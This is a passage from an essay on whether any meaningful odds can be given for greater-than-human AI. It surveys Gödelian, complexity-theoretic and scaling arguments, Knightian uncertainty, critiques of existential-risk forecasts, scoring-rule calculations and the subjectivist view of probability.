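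The usual reply is that neither man showed that human beings can see that *G* is true. A mathematician can see that *G* is true *if the system is consistent*, but the system can prove that too. She has an advantage only if she knows that the system is consistent. She may have good reasons to think so for a short list of axioms, but nobody knows how she could check the consistency of a program complicated enough to do everything a human mathematician does.

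She can't settle the matter by examining her own reasoning either. If that reasoning amounts to a consistent formal system, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that she can't use it to prove its own consistency. She may be confident that it is consistent and still be wrong. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years on a system he believed consistent until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902. Penrose's version of the argument also relies on confidence rather than proof, since it begins with "I trust my own mathematical reasoning".

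Lucas knew of this reply and tried to put the burden on his opponent. In a 1996 talk, quoted by Anand in *The Mechanist's Challenge*, he imagined setting two examinations for anyone who offers a machine as a model of the mind. The first asks whether they will vouch for the machine's consistency. If they won't, the machine fails, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that 2 and 2 make 5. If they will, the machine fails the second, because everyone then knows that *G* is true and the machine can't prove it.

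Human beings would fail a test of consistency too. People hold contradictory beliefs all the time without concluding that 2 and 2 make 5. When they notice a contradiction, they drop one of the beliefs, and a program could do the same. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) notes that Alan Turing, who founded the theory of computation, had suggested giving up consistency as the obvious way around Gödel's theorem.

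Gödel himself drew a more careful conclusion. According to *The Code of Mathematics* (2018), he thought that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any machine or some truths of arithmetic are absolutely unsolvable. He was inclined to believe the first, but his theorem doesn't rule out the second. More recently, *Provability of Consistency* (2026) questions whether machines are unable to prove their own consistency at all. It argues that the statement a formal system can't prove is stronger than consistency requires, and that ordinary arithmetic can verify its own consistency in the sense the mathematician David Hilbert had in mind.

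Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, the consequences for AI might be small. A machine that could never prove its own Gödel statement might still outperform the best humans at virtually every intellectual task, including nearly all of mathematics. Penrose also thinks the brain surpasses ordinary computers by using quantum processes, but Chalmers has pointed out that engineers could build a device that uses the same processes. Someone who puts the odds for 2060 at 50% if the argument is unsound might therefore still put them at 40% if it is sound. If she gives the argument a 10% chance of being sound, her overall estimate falls from 50% to 49%. Penrose would object that a computer's failure to prove its Gödel statement is only a symptom of a general lack of understanding. On that view, her estimate should be nearer 45%.

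### Systems that mathematics cannot model

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025), the entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith reach a stronger conclusion without assuming that the mind is more than physical. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) restates their argument and answers objections. They argue that computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. If nobody can obtain an adequate model of human intelligence, no amount of computing power will reproduce it.

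They think nobody can, because a human being in her surroundings is a *complex system*. Such a system evolves, constantly exchanges energy with its environment, and has no fixed set of possible states. Its behaviour is also *non-ergodic*, which means that following one case, even for a long time, doesn't give the same average as looking at many cases at once.

They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average holding across a huge crowd of gamblers grows by 5% a round, reaching about $131 per dollar staked after 100 rounds. But a gambler who wins 50 rounds and loses 50 has about half a cent left of each dollar, because a win and a loss together multiply her money by 0.9. A few enormous winners account for the crowd's average, so it can't be used to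 predict how a typical gambler will do.

Machine learning depends on a related assumption that later data will come from the same distribution as the training data, with the same kinds of cases turning up as often as before. If so, a system that does well on its training data can be expected to do well later. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because people keep creating situations that no earlier sample could represent.

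They also answer Chalmers's argument from brain emulation. They accept that a computer could simulate a brain if somebody supplied the equations and the starting state, but argue that nobody can supply them, because a brain has roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. They add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one course of events and would not predict how an open environment will develop.

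The computer scientist William Rapaport doubts that engineers need any such model. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), he points out that most AI researchers want to match what people can do and don't need to copy how the brain does it. He compares the argument to saying that we can't reach the moon because the only way there is by ladder and no ladder can be long enough, when a rocket could make the trip.

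He also separates two meanings of "cannot". Mathematicians may currently have no method for modelling complex systems, or no such method may be possible. Landgrebe and Smith claim the second, and their example of this kind of impossibility is Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Rapaport replies that they offer no such proof for their own claim. Much of their evidence concerns existing forms of mathematics, and for future forms they cite famous physicists who thought a sufficient breakthrough impossible.

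Engineers also don't need a perfect model. People deal with a complex world using partial and often mistaken ideas of it. Rapaport notes that a self-driving car is a better driver than a human if it has fewer serious accidents, even if it isn't provably safe.

I find the statistical part of the argument the weakest, 

a critic might add, because the lack of a guarantee is not a guarantee of failure. When later cases differ from the training data, a learning system may do badly or well, depending on how they differ and what it has learned. Human beings also learn from a past that differs from their future. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain copes with new situations without preparation, so at least one physical system can do it, and nobody had to write down a model of that system first. Their point about exact simulation also concedes a good deal. A simulated brain that behaved as one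 person might have behaved would be a human-level AI, even if it predicted nothing.

One of their more specific claims now looks doubtful. In the first edition, they called it "impossible to even begin to collect" enough data to train a network that could respond appropriately in any conversation. In 2023 Rapaport remarked that ChatGPT could arguably do so, though he added that it didn't understand what it was saying.

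Landgrebe and Smith distrust evidence of this kind, with some reason. In February 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, stopped reporting results on a well-known test of whether AI can fix real software faults, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently and finding serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the reference solutions, presumably because the solutions were in their training data. Training on the answers raises a model's score, while faulty tests that reject correct solutions lower it. Landgrebe and Smith say that such audits weaken the case for general intelligence in machines but do not show that it is impossible.

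If their argument is sound, the odds are zero for every date. Someone who would otherwise put the odds at 50%, but thinks the argument has a 10% chance of being sound, would lower them to 45%. To lower them to 5% on this argument alone, that person would have to be 90% sure it is sound.

### A claimed proof that learning is intractable

Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists offers a mathematical proof. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a human being exists in principle. They claim to prove that nobody can find such a program by learning from data in any realistic amount of time.

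"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of a situation and something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her program only has to do slightly better than chance at choosing a behaviour that a person might show in a given situation, and she only has to succeed in producing such a program some of the time.

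The proof then compares her task with one that is already known to be *intractable*, which means, roughly, that the time needed to solve it grows explosively with the size of the problem. (Trying every setting of 100 switches, at a billion settings a second, would take about 40 trillion years, and each extra switch would double the time.) It goes as follows:

1. In the known problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, a solver receives strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label that is also 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which. Work by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that no fast method can do this reliably.
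2. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for learning human-like behaviour.
3. Give her method the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
4. Test the program it produces on fresh examples, repeating the whole process several times. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program exists. If not, none does.
5. Her method would then solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible. So she can't have such a method.

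Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and they call today's systems "decoys".

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy thinks the third step fails. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he observes that Dr. Ingenia needed a method that works on human behaviour. The strings in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow almost any pattern, and nobody has shown that human behaviour contains patterns like the hard ones. A method could work on human behaviour and fail on those strings, just as a child can learn English without being able to break a cipher.

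Guerzhoy shows that the proof must be flawed by applying it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", the mathematics stays the same, and the proof implies that no program can feasibly learn to label the photographs. But researchers trained a network to do so in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

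According to him, van Rooij and colleagues have proved that no fast method can learn *every* pattern that a fast program could generate. Computer scientists already knew this. Whether a fast method can learn the particular patterns in human behaviour is a separate question. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, a person's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and her sentences mostly obey grammar. Learning methods also have *inductive biases*, which are built-in tendencies to favour some patterns over others. A method whose biases suit photographs can learn from them quickly even if it would fail on arbitrary data.

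A defender could try to repair the proof by finding some part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as a good cipher. Someone who encrypts messages with a secret random key produces such behaviour, but an AI doesn't need to predict her coded messages to match her abilities. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that a repair is impossible, or that he has proved human-like behaviour learnable.

The theorem is also in tension with what language models already do. A chatbot's reply to a question is often something a person would say, while a random string of letters almost never is, so present systems seem to beat chance by a wide margin. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that AI looks human-like only in lenient tests, and that it goes wrong in exponentially many situations. Strictly, their theorem concerns how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so success at one level of complexity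 doesn't refute it. But the theorem's standard is only slightly better than chance, and failing a stricter test doesn't show that a system falls short of that standard.

In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy raises a more general problem for anyone who thinks that physical processes produced the human mind but that producing one is intractable. They must accept either that problems that look intractable have fast solutions, which most computer scientists doubt but nobody has disproved, or that human evolution was an exponentially unlikely accident. Our existence alone can't rule out such an accident, as the discussion of observers and luck showed, but it is a lot to assume in order to defend the intractability argument.

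A repaired proof would rule out learning human-like behaviour from examples of it, by present or future methods. It would not obviously rule out brain emulation, which starts from the brain's structure. Someone might put the chance of a greater-than-human program by 2060 at 50% if the proof is not repaired, and at 5% if it is, because routes such as brain emulation would remain. If they also give the proof a 10% chance of being repaired, their overall estimate is 45.5%.

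### One scale or many

"Greater than human" suggests that intelligence is measured on a single scale, like height. Rapaport asks what that scale is, and whether a machine would have to be better than the best musician, the best politician and the best judge. People often call the abilities of today's AI "jagged", because a system may be far above the human level at one task and far below it at another that seems easier. For example, a chess program that no grandmaster can beat can't do algebra. If there is no correct way to combine such uneven abilities into one score, there may be no fact about whether a machine is more intelligent than a person overall, in which case the odds of building such a machine would be undefined.

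The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies that exists or soon will.

The definition used here avoids both complaints, though they are fair criticisms of imprecise talk about intelligence. It leaves open what technology the system uses, and it doesn't require combining the results into one score, because a system that outperforms humans on virtually every task would be ahead under any reasonable way of combining them.

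The definition is demanding, however, because a machine that falls short in even one ability doesn't meet it. Suppose that there are 20 broad abilities and that machines have a 95% chance of surpassing the best humans at each by 2060. If the abilities advance independently, the chance that machines surpass people at all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If they all advance together, it is 95%. People who think of intelligence as one thing tend to expect the abilities to advance together, while people who think of it as a bundle of separate skills should expect something closer to independence. Whether intelligence can be measured on a single scale therefore affects the odds, even though the definition doesn't require such a scale.

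Suppose our forecaster now gives a 10% chance, which she had not allowed for before, that machines will still not surpass people in at least one important ability after 2060, however much they improve in the others. Her estimate falls from 50% to 45%. Even if machines do lack such an ability, one may well surpass people at nearly everything else by 2060, and it could change the world almost as much as a machine that surpassed them at everything.

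### Whether scaling is enough

Much of the recent progress in AI has come from *scaling*, which means training larger networks on more data with more computing power. "Scaling laws" describe how performance improves with these inputs. Sarma and colleagues consider them informative evidence for forecasting because they have held with some regularity. However, the laws don't predict which abilities will appear at which size, and several prominent researchers think scaling will never produce some of the necessary abilities.

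In an interview with the World Science Festival, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said it was always obvious that language models would improve with more data, and also obvious that this was "not enough to get to artificial general intelligence". He thinks the models approximate how people use words but lack the symbolic reasoning that general intelligence requires. In symbolic reasoning, a system applies explicit rules to symbols, as a student does when she solves an equation for *x*.

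Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks on which language models depend, stresses the importance of *world models*, internal pictures of how things behave that let a system predict the results of its actions. A child with a world model knows that a cup pushed off a table will fall, even if she has never pushed that cup off that table. The worry is that text leaves out too much about the world for a system to learn this from text alone.

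Guerzhoy reads LeCun's argument as one about learning. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can approximate a very wide range of functions, so a network could probably contain a world model, but nobody knows whether training on text would ever produce one. Marcus's argument is harder to classify, because he may mean either that current designs can't perform symbolic reasoning at all or that no network of this general kind could do so in a feasible amount of time.

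Defenders of scaling can point to past claims about limits that turned out to be wrong. In 2020 Bender and Alexander Koller gave the small language model GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", and it completed them wrongly. They argued that the task was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only on text. GPT-3, a much larger model of the same kind, could do simple sums. This failed prediction shows how hard it is to tell a permanent limit from a temporary one by looking at a model's mistakes, though it doesn't show that scaling will overcome every limit.

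Critics of scaling can still think that greater-than-human AI is possible. Rapaport agrees that statistical learning alone probably won't be enough, and suggests combining it with programs that reason by explicit rules. Bender and Koller allow that models trained on images as well as text, or on computer code and its results, might learn what they couldn't learn from text alone. If scaling stalls, researchers will have a strong incentive to try such combinations, and some already do.

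This argument therefore lowers forecasts for near dates by the largest proportion. Someone might give greater-than-human AI a 20% chance before 2030 if present methods are enough, and almost none if they aren't. A 10% chance that they aren't enough lowers her forecast to 18%. For 2060, she might give 50% if present methods are enough, and 20% if they aren't, since another method could succeed by then. The same 10% doubt lowers that forecast from 50% to 47%. Many people would put the chance that something is missing much higher than 10%. At 60%, her forecasts fall to 8% for 2030 and 32% for 2060.

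Several weak arguments can also add up. Suppose she gives each of three arguments a 10% chance of being correct: Lucas and Penrose's, Landgrebe and Smith's, and a repaired version of van Rooij's proof. Suppose also, for simplicity, that any one of them, if correct, would rule out greater-than-human AI completely. If the arguments are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.9³, or about 73%, and her 50% estimate for 2060 falls to 36%.

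## The case that no odds can be given without past instances

Some critics accept that engineers might build greater-than-human AI but think that any odds given for it are meaningless, because odds come from counting past cases and here there are none. The forecaster who lowered her estimate for 2060 from 50% to 36%, for example, had to choose both the initial 50% and a 10% chance for each of three arguments. The arguments gave her no basis for choosing 10% over 3% or 30%.

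### Single cases

The Victorian logician John Venn, who defended the frequency reading of probability, saw that two reference classes can support opposite advice about the same man. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine Englishmen out of ten but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis, and that John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis. Both figures can be correct, but Venn thought that nothing follows from them about Smith himself. A doctor would probably decide that his tuberculosis matters more than his nationality, but she would be relying on her knowledge of medicine, because the figures don't show which class to use.

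The mathematician Richard von Mises built a strict definition on this idea in *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, a 1940 address. He starts from an endless sequence of results, such as throws of a die. As the sequence goes on, the proportion of sixes must settle towards a fixed value. That value must also stay the same if a gambler bets only on throws chosen by a rule based on earlier results, so no betting system works. The probability of a six is this fixed value. An event that belongs to no such sequence has no probability in this sense, and von Mises refused to apply his theory to the question of whether Napoleon was a real person or a "solar myth".

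He did not forbid anyone to say that Napoleon probably existed. He compared "probability" with "energy", a word people use every day in ways that physics doesn't cover. Similarly, people may have good or bad reasons for expecting greater-than-human AI, even though it has no probability under his definition.

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight gave economists two terms they still use. *Risk* is when people know how the outcomes are distributed in a group of cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with house fires. *Uncertainty* is when they don't, usually because the situation is too unusual to group with others. An insurer can get rid of risk by covering thousands of houses, since the total number of fires hardly varies from year to year, but nobody can do this with a single event that has no similar cases.

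John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, treated the difference as a matter of degree. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. At the far end he put the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years' time and the obsolescence of a new invention. About such matters, he wrote, "We simply do not know". (The war began two and a half years later.)

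Neither economist concluded that people should disregard such events. Keynes added at once that the need to act forces us to behave as if we had worked out the probabilities. Knight thought that when only one case is at stake, people act the same way whether or not the odds are measurable, because they turn their opinion into odds and act on those. A student deciding whether to spend ten years training as a radiologist has to act on some opinion about AI, even if it is only that things will stay much as they are.

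Knight also saw that when events can't be grouped, we can instead group the judgements of a single person. He thought this worked only to some extent, because we can't cleanly separate the quality of somebody's judgement from luck. Still, calibration tests are based on this idea, and the modern critics have to explain why it doesn't justify forecasts of AI.

### Induction, deduction and judgement

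The fullest recent version of the objection is about a different event, human extinction caused by AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic only by induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or appeal to the forecaster's own judgement. They think all three fail for extinction. They don't object in principle to giving a unique event a probability, and they say better evidence could change their minds.

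Narayanan and Kapoor describe induction as a scale. Past tosses are an excellent guide to the next toss of a coin. For car accidents, an insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it compares, which is accurate enough for setting prices. Political events are harder to predict. No country had ever left the euro when people began to ask whether Greece would, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, pointed out that one could compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is much further along the scale. In their view, the proposed comparisons, such as the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, are no help in estimating whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

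Deduction can work even when nobody has seen the event. Their example is an asteroid impact large enough to wreck civilisation. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how frequency falls as energy rises and extend that trend to impacts larger than any on record. If each tenfold increase in energy made impacts ten times rarer, an impact a thousand times as energetic as the typical yearly one would happen about once in a thousand years. Physicists can also estimate, partly from nuclear weapons tests, how much energy would throw up enough dust to ruin harvests around the world. The trend then gives the odds of an impact with that much energy.

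Even by Narayanan and Kapoor's account, an event that has never happened can have well-founded odds if a trustworthy theory connects it to events that have happened, so the simplest form of the objection is wrong. They object that AI has no such theory. People have tried to supply one by assuming that an AI would need about as many computations as a human brain, but the estimates that Shulman and Bostrom use for simulating even one neuron differ by a factor of a thousand or more. Nobody knows whether the amount of computation matters most, either.

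The same technique quickly becomes unreliable for risks other than asteroids. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal takes a list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, whose death tolls follow a neat mathematical curve, and extends the curve until it reaches the whole human race. This gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause human extinction in the next 50 years. But the death tolls in the data span a factor of about a thousand, and the extension covers another factor of ten million. If the curve bends down very slightly, the estimate falls by a factor of a thousand or more.

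Another method is to break an unprecedented event into steps that have precedents. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 estimates of disasters that could end civilisation or humanity. For example, one can estimate the chance that influenza research will cause a pandemic by multiplying the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection then escapes. Two sets of researchers applied this model to the same risk and got answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million. Beard and colleagues still defend giving numbers, because people who divide money between hazards have to compare those hazards somehow.

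Multiplying steps can also mislead when each step looks reasonable. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He had listed six stages Trump would have to survive and given him an even chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. Trump won, and Silver later agreed that his figure had been far too low. titotal thinks Silver probably went wrong by treating the stages as independent, when a candidate who has survived four of them is likely to be strong enough for the fifth. Anyone who multiplies the steps to greater-than-human AI can make the same mistake.

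The remaining basis for odds is judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a hunch adds no evidence of its own, because it must come from past cases or from some picture of how the world works. If neither is any good, the hunch isn't either. A careful forecaster also allows for the chance that her whole way of thinking about the problem is wrong, but she can't calculate that chance from any model, so she has to guess it.

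As evidence, they point to how widely the answers vary. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for example, the high estimates from AI experts were at least a hundred times the low estimates from superforecasters. titotal describes an experiment that provides stronger evidence, because it changed only how the question was asked. When researchers asked college graduates for a percentage, the median chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, they first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked people to complete "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. The graduates were not experts, but at least one of these medians must be wildly wrong.

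Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates run too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then spend their careers among others who think so. The logarithmic score may also raise estimates, because it sets no limit on the penalty for giving a near-zero chance to something that happens. A forecaster torn between one in a million and 1% therefore has a reason to choose a number near 1%.

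### Odds and public justification

A government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, whereas someone who publishes odds for a horse race doesn't, because people can ignore the odds. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. The ban would seriously hurt some companies and researchers, who could fairly ask for the reason. A forecaster's estimate of a 10% chance of disaster is a poor answer if she can't explain how she arrived at it.

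This argument does not depend on whether the 10% is sensible to believe. A juror who is 90% sure that a man is guilty because of a feeling about his face still has no right to convict him. Likewise, a minister could hold a well-calibrated opinion about AI and still be unable to justify a law with it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies and other private decision-makers may find forecasts useful.

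Molly Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, which collects and combines forecasts, answered Narayanan and Kapoor on an online forum in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She mainly argues that people who reject numbers still make estimates, but in vaguer words. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and they say that restricting AI development would probably make the danger worse. The second claim is itself a forecast about an unprecedented situation, and Hickman asks how much worse they think the danger would get.

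She also gives an example of what numbers can add. In the winter of 2021–22, the press disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine, with some headlines saying it would not. The combined forecast on Metaculus was 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion. Readers could see from the forecasts how much opinion was moving, which they could not see from the headlines. This is good evidence that forecasts of political events can be useful, but it is weaker evidence about AI, since wars have a long history and the troops were visible from space.

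Another of her examples supports her, perhaps unintentionally, by showing how numbers can expose a mistake. She imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction by AI at one in a million and the chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the American power grid at 1%. After the attack happens, the person raises the risk of extinction to one in a thousand. This violates Bayes' theorem, under which the new probability can be at most the old one divided by the probability of the evidence, or 0.000001 ÷ 0.01, which is one in ten thousand. Nobody could have noticed the mistake if the person had gone from "negligible" to "very unlikely".

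Hickman's reply shows that numbers help people to state and correct their opinions, but it doesn't show that a government may impose heavy burdens because of them. A critic of the justification argument might say that if a government declines to regulate and people are harmed, they could also ask for a reason, and "nobody could calculate the odds" would not satisfy them. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. Whether that is fair depends on political values and how severe the restriction is, as well as on probability. They say that forecasts need less justification when they support less burdensome measures, such as preparing for economic disruption.

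### The forecasters F and G

A forecaster who can't explain her estimate may still have an excellent record, as Knight's remark about grouping a person's judgements suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record can't show whether she exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the exact probability of each event in a large set. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that she reports 1% for anything less likely than that, even an event with a one in a million chance.

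F is plainly the better forecaster. But they calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better average score. They conclude that a habit of overestimating tiny risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

These are order-of-magnitude figures, and including the constants they leave out raises them to about two billion and two trillion. The constants matter far less than the fact that F and G forecast *different* events. G can beat F by luck if she gets more events whose chances are near 0 or 1, which are easy to score well on. F's real advantage is so small that it takes a vast number of forecasts for this luck to even out.

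Forecasting tournaments usually avoid the problem by asking everybody the same questions. F and G would then get identical scores on 99% of the events, and only the other 1% could separate them. Call G's lowest forecast ε, which is 0.01 here. Averaged over all the events, F's expected advantage on the logarithmic score is about ε²/4, and the variance of the difference between their scores is also about ε²/4. (These figures use natural logarithms, but the choice makes no difference to the result.) If the total difference roughly follows a normal curve, the number of forecasts needed is:

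N = *z*² × variance ÷ (average advantage)² = *z*² × (ε²/4) ÷ (ε²/4)² = 4*z*²/ε²

Here *z* is 1.645, because 95% of the area under a normal curve lies above the point 1.645 standard deviations below its mean. The result is about 108,000. For the Brier score, the average advantage is about ε³/3 and the variance is about ε⁴/3, so the number is 3*z*²/ε², or about 81,000. The normal curve is only a rough guide, because in a set of 108,000, only about five of the events that separate F and G would happen.

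Most of the 108,000 questions would be wasted, because F and G agree on nearly all of them. An organiser who used only questions to which F gives a probability below 1% would need about a thousand.

| Forecasts needed for a 95% chance that F beats G | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | About 100 million | About 1 trillion |
| Different events, with the constants included | About 2 billion | About 2 trillion |
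| Same events | About 108,000 | About 81,000 |
| Same events, only those that F puts below 1% | About 1,080 | About 810 |

Testing the disagreement that worries them, between 1% and one in a million, takes even fewer questions. Suppose G gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, F gives each of them one in a million, and none happens. The chance of that outcome was 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, under G's forecasts and nearly 100% under F's. The outcome would therefore be fairly strong evidence against G.

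An organiser has to choose such questions before anyone knows the outcomes. If people judged forecasters only on the disasters that happened, a forecaster who always predicted disaster would seem the wisest. Lerch and his colleagues call this the "forecaster's dilemma", and they discuss scoring rules that avoid it while still giving extra weight to extreme events. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that no scoring rule adequately penalises forecasters for exaggerating small risks therefore looks too strong.

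Their conclusion about extinction can still hold after the correction, because it is hard to find 300 suitable questions. The questions would have to resolve within a few years, be largely independent, and be similar enough to extinction by AI for skill at one to count as skill at the other. If someone with a superb record of predicting elections announced that aliens would land next year, a landing would be no more credible. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) concede much of this in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, although Tetlock did more than anyone to establish forecasting tournaments. They say such tournaments are badly suited to existential risk because forecasters wait too long to learn whether they were right, and good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

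Karger and colleagues suggest also grading forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgements. This has worked in some practical cases, such as forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the method works when effort brings people closer to the truth. If there is little evidence to find, the easiest way to predict other people's forecasts is to start from the last published median, and everyone may then agree on a bad estimate.

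### From extinction to surpassing human intelligence

Most disputes about the odds of greater-than-human AI are over whether the chance by some date is nearer 5% or 60%, and a track record can test forecasts in that range much more easily than forecasts of tiny risks. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives each of a set of independent events a 30% chance and another gives each a 60% chance. The first has an expected advantage of 0.09 per event on the Brier score, with a variance of about 0.076, so after about 25 events she is 95% likely to have the better score. The US intelligence agency's tournament, in which superforecasters became known, mostly used questions that its organisers expected to have between a 10% and a 90% chance. The results therefore tell us little about superforecasters' skill with one-in-a-million risks, but that range covers much of the argument about AI.

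The effect of wording should also be smaller. Asking for "1 in X" moved the extinction estimate by a factor of 600,000, but an estimate of 40% could not move that far unless people were ready to call the event almost impossible. Sarma and colleagues found that framing moves AI dates by ten to fifteen years, which is still serious because it can turn a forecast for 2040 into one for 2055.

The objection that there are no comparable cases mostly applies here too. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the proposed comparisons don't help with the odds of developing superintelligent AI. The objection that there is no theory also applies. Researchers can extrapolate from past test scores, much as astronomers do from past impacts, but astronomers have an independent estimate of how much energy would cause a global disaster. Nobody knows what score, on what test, would mean that a system outperformed the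 best humans at virtually every intellectual task. The suspicion that enthusiasts choose AI as a career also applies directly to their estimates of how capable it will become.

Yet Narayanan and Kapoor are much less pessimistic about forecasting AI milestones, such as scores on particular tests or effects on the economy. They accept a forecaster's success with earlier milestones as evidence that she will do well with later ones, because the events are no longer unique or rare. They worry instead that the outcomes are either ambiguous or too easy. In 2024, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, but only because the question defined parity by graduate examinations in mathematics, physics and computer science. They added that if they thought real parity was that likely before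 2040, they would want governments to treat the safe arrival of AGI as a global priority.

This concession answers the claim that nobody's judgement about AI can ever earn trust. But 25 AI milestones test a forecaster's judgement less well than 25 independent questions would, because most of them depend on the same chips, money and research ideas. If progress is unexpectedly fast for two years, a forecaster who predicted early dates will be right about nearly all of them, and her record may reflect one lucky guess about the pace.

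Milestones may also fail to test the belief that matters most. Suppose two forecasters have predicted every test result correctly for years. One thinks present methods are enough to reach greater-than-human AI, while the other agrees with Gary Marcus that they lack something essential. Their records are identical, but the first may put the chance of reaching it by 2060 at 80% and the second at 20%. To learn which of them to trust before then, somebody has to find an earlier milestone on which they disagree.

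## The case that a degree of belief is a legitimate probability

One forecaster puts the chance of greater-than-human AI by 2060 at 80% and another puts it at 20%, but neither can point to a record of similar cases. *Subjectivists* hold that both figures are still probabilities. They take a probability to be a degree of belief, or *credence*, and say a person can bet on something that has never happened as easily as on a coin toss.

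### Belief as a price

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, worked out this account in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He proposed to measure a belief by "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it" (quoted in Joyce 1998, *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*). He didn't want to measure beliefs by how strong they feel, because people often feel nothing about the things they are surest of.

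Ramsey's example is a walker at a crossroads who thinks she knows the way but isn't certain. She sees a man across the fields and could go over to ask him. Suppose the wrong road would delay her by an hour, and she would spend at most 15 minutes on asking. Asking is worth 60 minutes times her probability of being wrong. At her limit this equals 15 minutes, so her probability of being wrong is 15/60, or 25%, and her credence that she has the right road is 75%, even if she has no record of earlier visits to this crossroads.

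Bruno de Finetti independently set out a similar account in *La prévision* (1937). According to Berkovitz's *On de Finetti’s instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, he argued that no objective reading of probability makes sense. In his view, even a coin has no probability of its own. People only have beliefs about the coin, and past tosses matter because they are evidence. A forecaster of greater-than-human AI has much less evidence than a gambler, but her probability is also a degree of belief.

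The American statistician Leonard Savage started from choices instead of prices in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Suppose someone can choose between two bets, one that pays $100 if greater-than-human AI exists by 2030 and one that pays $100 if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If she prefers the AI bet when 30 balls are red and the urn bet when 50 are, her credence that such AI will exist by then is between 30% and 50%, and further choices narrow it down. This works even for people who are cautious with money, because both bets have the same prize. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules acts as if she had a single set of probabilities and used them to choose the option with the highest expected value. One of the rules is that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C.

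### The Dutch book

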